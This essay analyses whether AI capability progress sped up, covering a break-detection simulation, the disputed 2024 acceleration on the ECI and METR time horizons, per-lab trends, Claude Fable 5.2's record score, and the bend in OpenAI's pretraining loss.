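*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a simulation in which researchers generated artificial benchmark scores from capabilities that rose at a constant rate and, in some runs, later sped up. They estimated capability from the scores alone, then fitted two joined lines to the frontier models' estimates, estimating the break date from the data. They counted a speed-up as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

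With moderate noise, a doubled rate was detected within two to three months when every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made little difference, even when the rate rose eightfold.

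When nothing had changed, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

An alarm from this method is therefore weak evidence. Even if the method never missed a real speed-up, an alarm would multiply the odds of a speed-up by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. A forecaster who began with a 10% chance of a speed-up would end with about 23%. The final figure would be 44% with the lowest false-alarm rate and 17% with the highest. The researchers recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation.

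### The disputed speed-up of 2024

On real data, the same method placed a break in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of 2. Epoch AI reported a 90% speed-up in the ECI at the same date, and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but a break date estimated from so few frontier models is imprecise, so the gap doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause.

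Epoch AI's April 2026 study used a stricter test. Adding a bend to a curve always helps it fit old data, so Epoch fitted each of its eight curves to the earlier scores and measured how well it predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. Epoch also checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve did best. The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of maths tests showed a speed-up, but the index built from the coding test WeirdML did not.

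Epoch suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, had not targeted WeirdML's unusual restrictions. The three measures on which progress sped up focus on maths and programming, where a computer can check answers and such training is easiest. Epoch therefore warned that progress in other skills may have sped up less.

Lewis argues that a change in the tests may explain the bend. From 2024, benchmark makers released many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. These tests also separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply than older tests do.

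He finds a similar change within METR's suite. The easiest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions, while most of the others require many actions in sequence. On those longer tasks, as in the 30-step test, a small gain per step produces a large gain in the score. Steady progress would therefore seem to speed up as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. METR's total score does begin to rise faster at about 25%, which is roughly the share of short tasks in the suite.

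Two other details fit this explanation. WeirdML is a single test, so its mix of questions did not change in this way, and it showed no bend. The maths index contains one benchmark from before 2024, with 30 to 40% less discrimination than the rest, and the index's bend looks smaller than the ECI's. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizons share a flaw, so their agreement is weak evidence of a real speed-up.

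ErnestScribbler found that changing the human task times barely affected doubling times, but this does not address Lewis's objection, which concerns how sharply short and long tasks distinguish between models.

Lewis's own figures suggest a limit on how much the higher discrimination of newer benchmarks exaggerates late gains. An item response fit corrects for differences in discrimination, so they exaggerate late gains only if the fit underestimates them. In his rerun, newer benchmarks had about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones with the usual penalty on large values, and about twice without it. If the second figure is right, the penalty makes late gains look about 1.33 times (2/1.5) their true size. Correcting for this would reduce the slope ratio from 1.95 to about 1.5. The shift towards skills that suit reasoning models could explain more of the bend, and the fit does not correct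 for that shift.

### Splitting the frontier

A change in the tests should affect every lab at the same time. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist examined each lab's best models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's did so once, in late 2025. The post suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

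The next table checks this against Epoch AI's September 2026 data, using only the first and last scores in each period.

| Lab | Period | ECI points per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 17 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 11 |
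| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

The different timing counts against an explanation based only on the tests, but the averages hide changes in Anthropic's rate. It was 17 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model that could reason before answering, and then 9 points a year to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate in the last row also depends heavily on the final model. Ending at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Claude Fable 5, gives 16 points a year instead of 22.

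Non-reasoning models provide some evidence for Lewis. If the arrival of reasoning models were the whole explanation, records among non-reasoning models should have kept rising at their old rate. Epoch fits a single line of 6 points a year to them, but the record rose at 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.8 points in 15 months), then at 11 points a year to GPT-4.5 (7.6 points in eight months). A stretched scale would produce this pattern, but so could improvements from better data or reinforcement learning.

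A real speed-up in maths and programming is still likely, because a change in the tests alone would not easily explain why OpenAI pulled ahead when it did. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, and it has not been established that general capability began improving twice as fast. A better check would be to run models from before and after the break on one fixed set of questions with a wide range of difficulty, then compare the rates of improvement with and without the reasoning questions.

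### Claude Fable 5.2's record

On 11 November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The previous best was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain is larger than all but one of the 12 gains between the reasoning-model records up to June.

In Epoch AI's September data, recent frontier models have 90% intervals about six points wide. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2.0. The table applies the same uncertainty to both November scores.

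| Correlation between the two errors | Standard error of the gain | 90% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 8.2 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore probably better on the index, but the evidence that its gain is unusually large is weaker. If the errors are independent, a five-point gain is only about one standard error above the median record gain of 2.2 points.

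Scores can also change after a release as more results arrive. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 2.0 points, and GPT-5.2's interval was 8.0 points wide. By September, GPT-5.2 led by 0.3 points and its interval was 3.4 points wide. A revision of that size could remove nearly half of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

A forecast made before the release avoids the problem of searching old data for a break. Claude Fable 5.2 scored just above 173.7, the top of the 90% interval in Epoch's September forecast. Epoch changed its statistical model in November, so a forecaster should recalculate the old trend on the new index before treating the whole difference as a surprise.

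OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score within days, so an error specific to Claude Fable 5.2 is a less likely explanation. Both results rely on the same index, so Epoch's hand-graded tasks are a more independent check. If the October and November rounds are comparable, they are evidence of a real improvement by Anthropic but not of a similar advance by OpenAI.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

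Pretraining loss avoids threshold scoring because it measures the probability that a model gives to each token of a text. For $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(\text{token}_t\mid\text{earlier tokens})$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss history on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Pachocki argues that AI developers should use perplexity as a shared measure, because most other techniques draw on abilities that a model gains by learning to predict text.

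*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two joined lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss would fall by about 0.12 in the nine months after the break, compared with 0.09 in the four years before it.

The difference between the slopes is safer to report than their ratio of 7.1, because the first slope is close to zero and a small error in it can change the ratio a lot. If the true early rate were 0.044 a year, the ratio would halve to about 3.5, but the difference would fall only from 0.134 to 0.112 a year.

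A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have flattened the early trend. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes the problem:

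$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{L\times\text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.50 per token, and a new tokenizer represents the same text with 10% fewer tokens. Even if the model predicts the text equally well, its loss per token rises to 0.56, enough to hide two and a half years of progress at the early rate. This would create a single step in 2024 but would not by itself change the slope of the trend in 2026.

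The test text is another possible source of error. The same post reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape reflects a measurement artifact. The post's writer doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. A newer model may also have trained on more code that resembles OpenAI's. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares models trained on different datasets using ten benchmarks, despite the extra noise, rather than loss on a fixed text. Testing OpenAI's models on several other unseen texts would show whether the bend is specific to its code.

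Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists this among the drawbacks of basing limits on loss. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the loss hardly changed while the ECI rose by 27 points, so a forecaster who relied on loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

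The loss broke from its trend in 2026, but two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI (the latter used in Kinniment and colleagues' November update), did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on this mismatch. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If earlier models improved mainly by making better use of long reasoning, and recent ones mainly by predicting text better, capability could rise steadily while the loss first stalled and then fell quickly.

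The bend may also be a one-off. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. The next model, around March 2026, combined two years of delayed research, and larger training runs came soon after. If so, the underlying rate is closer to the average over the whole period, roughly 0.04 to 0.05 a year.

OpenAI's pretraining therefore probably did improve, but the data are weak evidence that overall capability sped up by as much. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the delayed progress is used up. A rate that stays near 0.156 a year through 2027 on several different texts would be evidence of a lasting speed-up.
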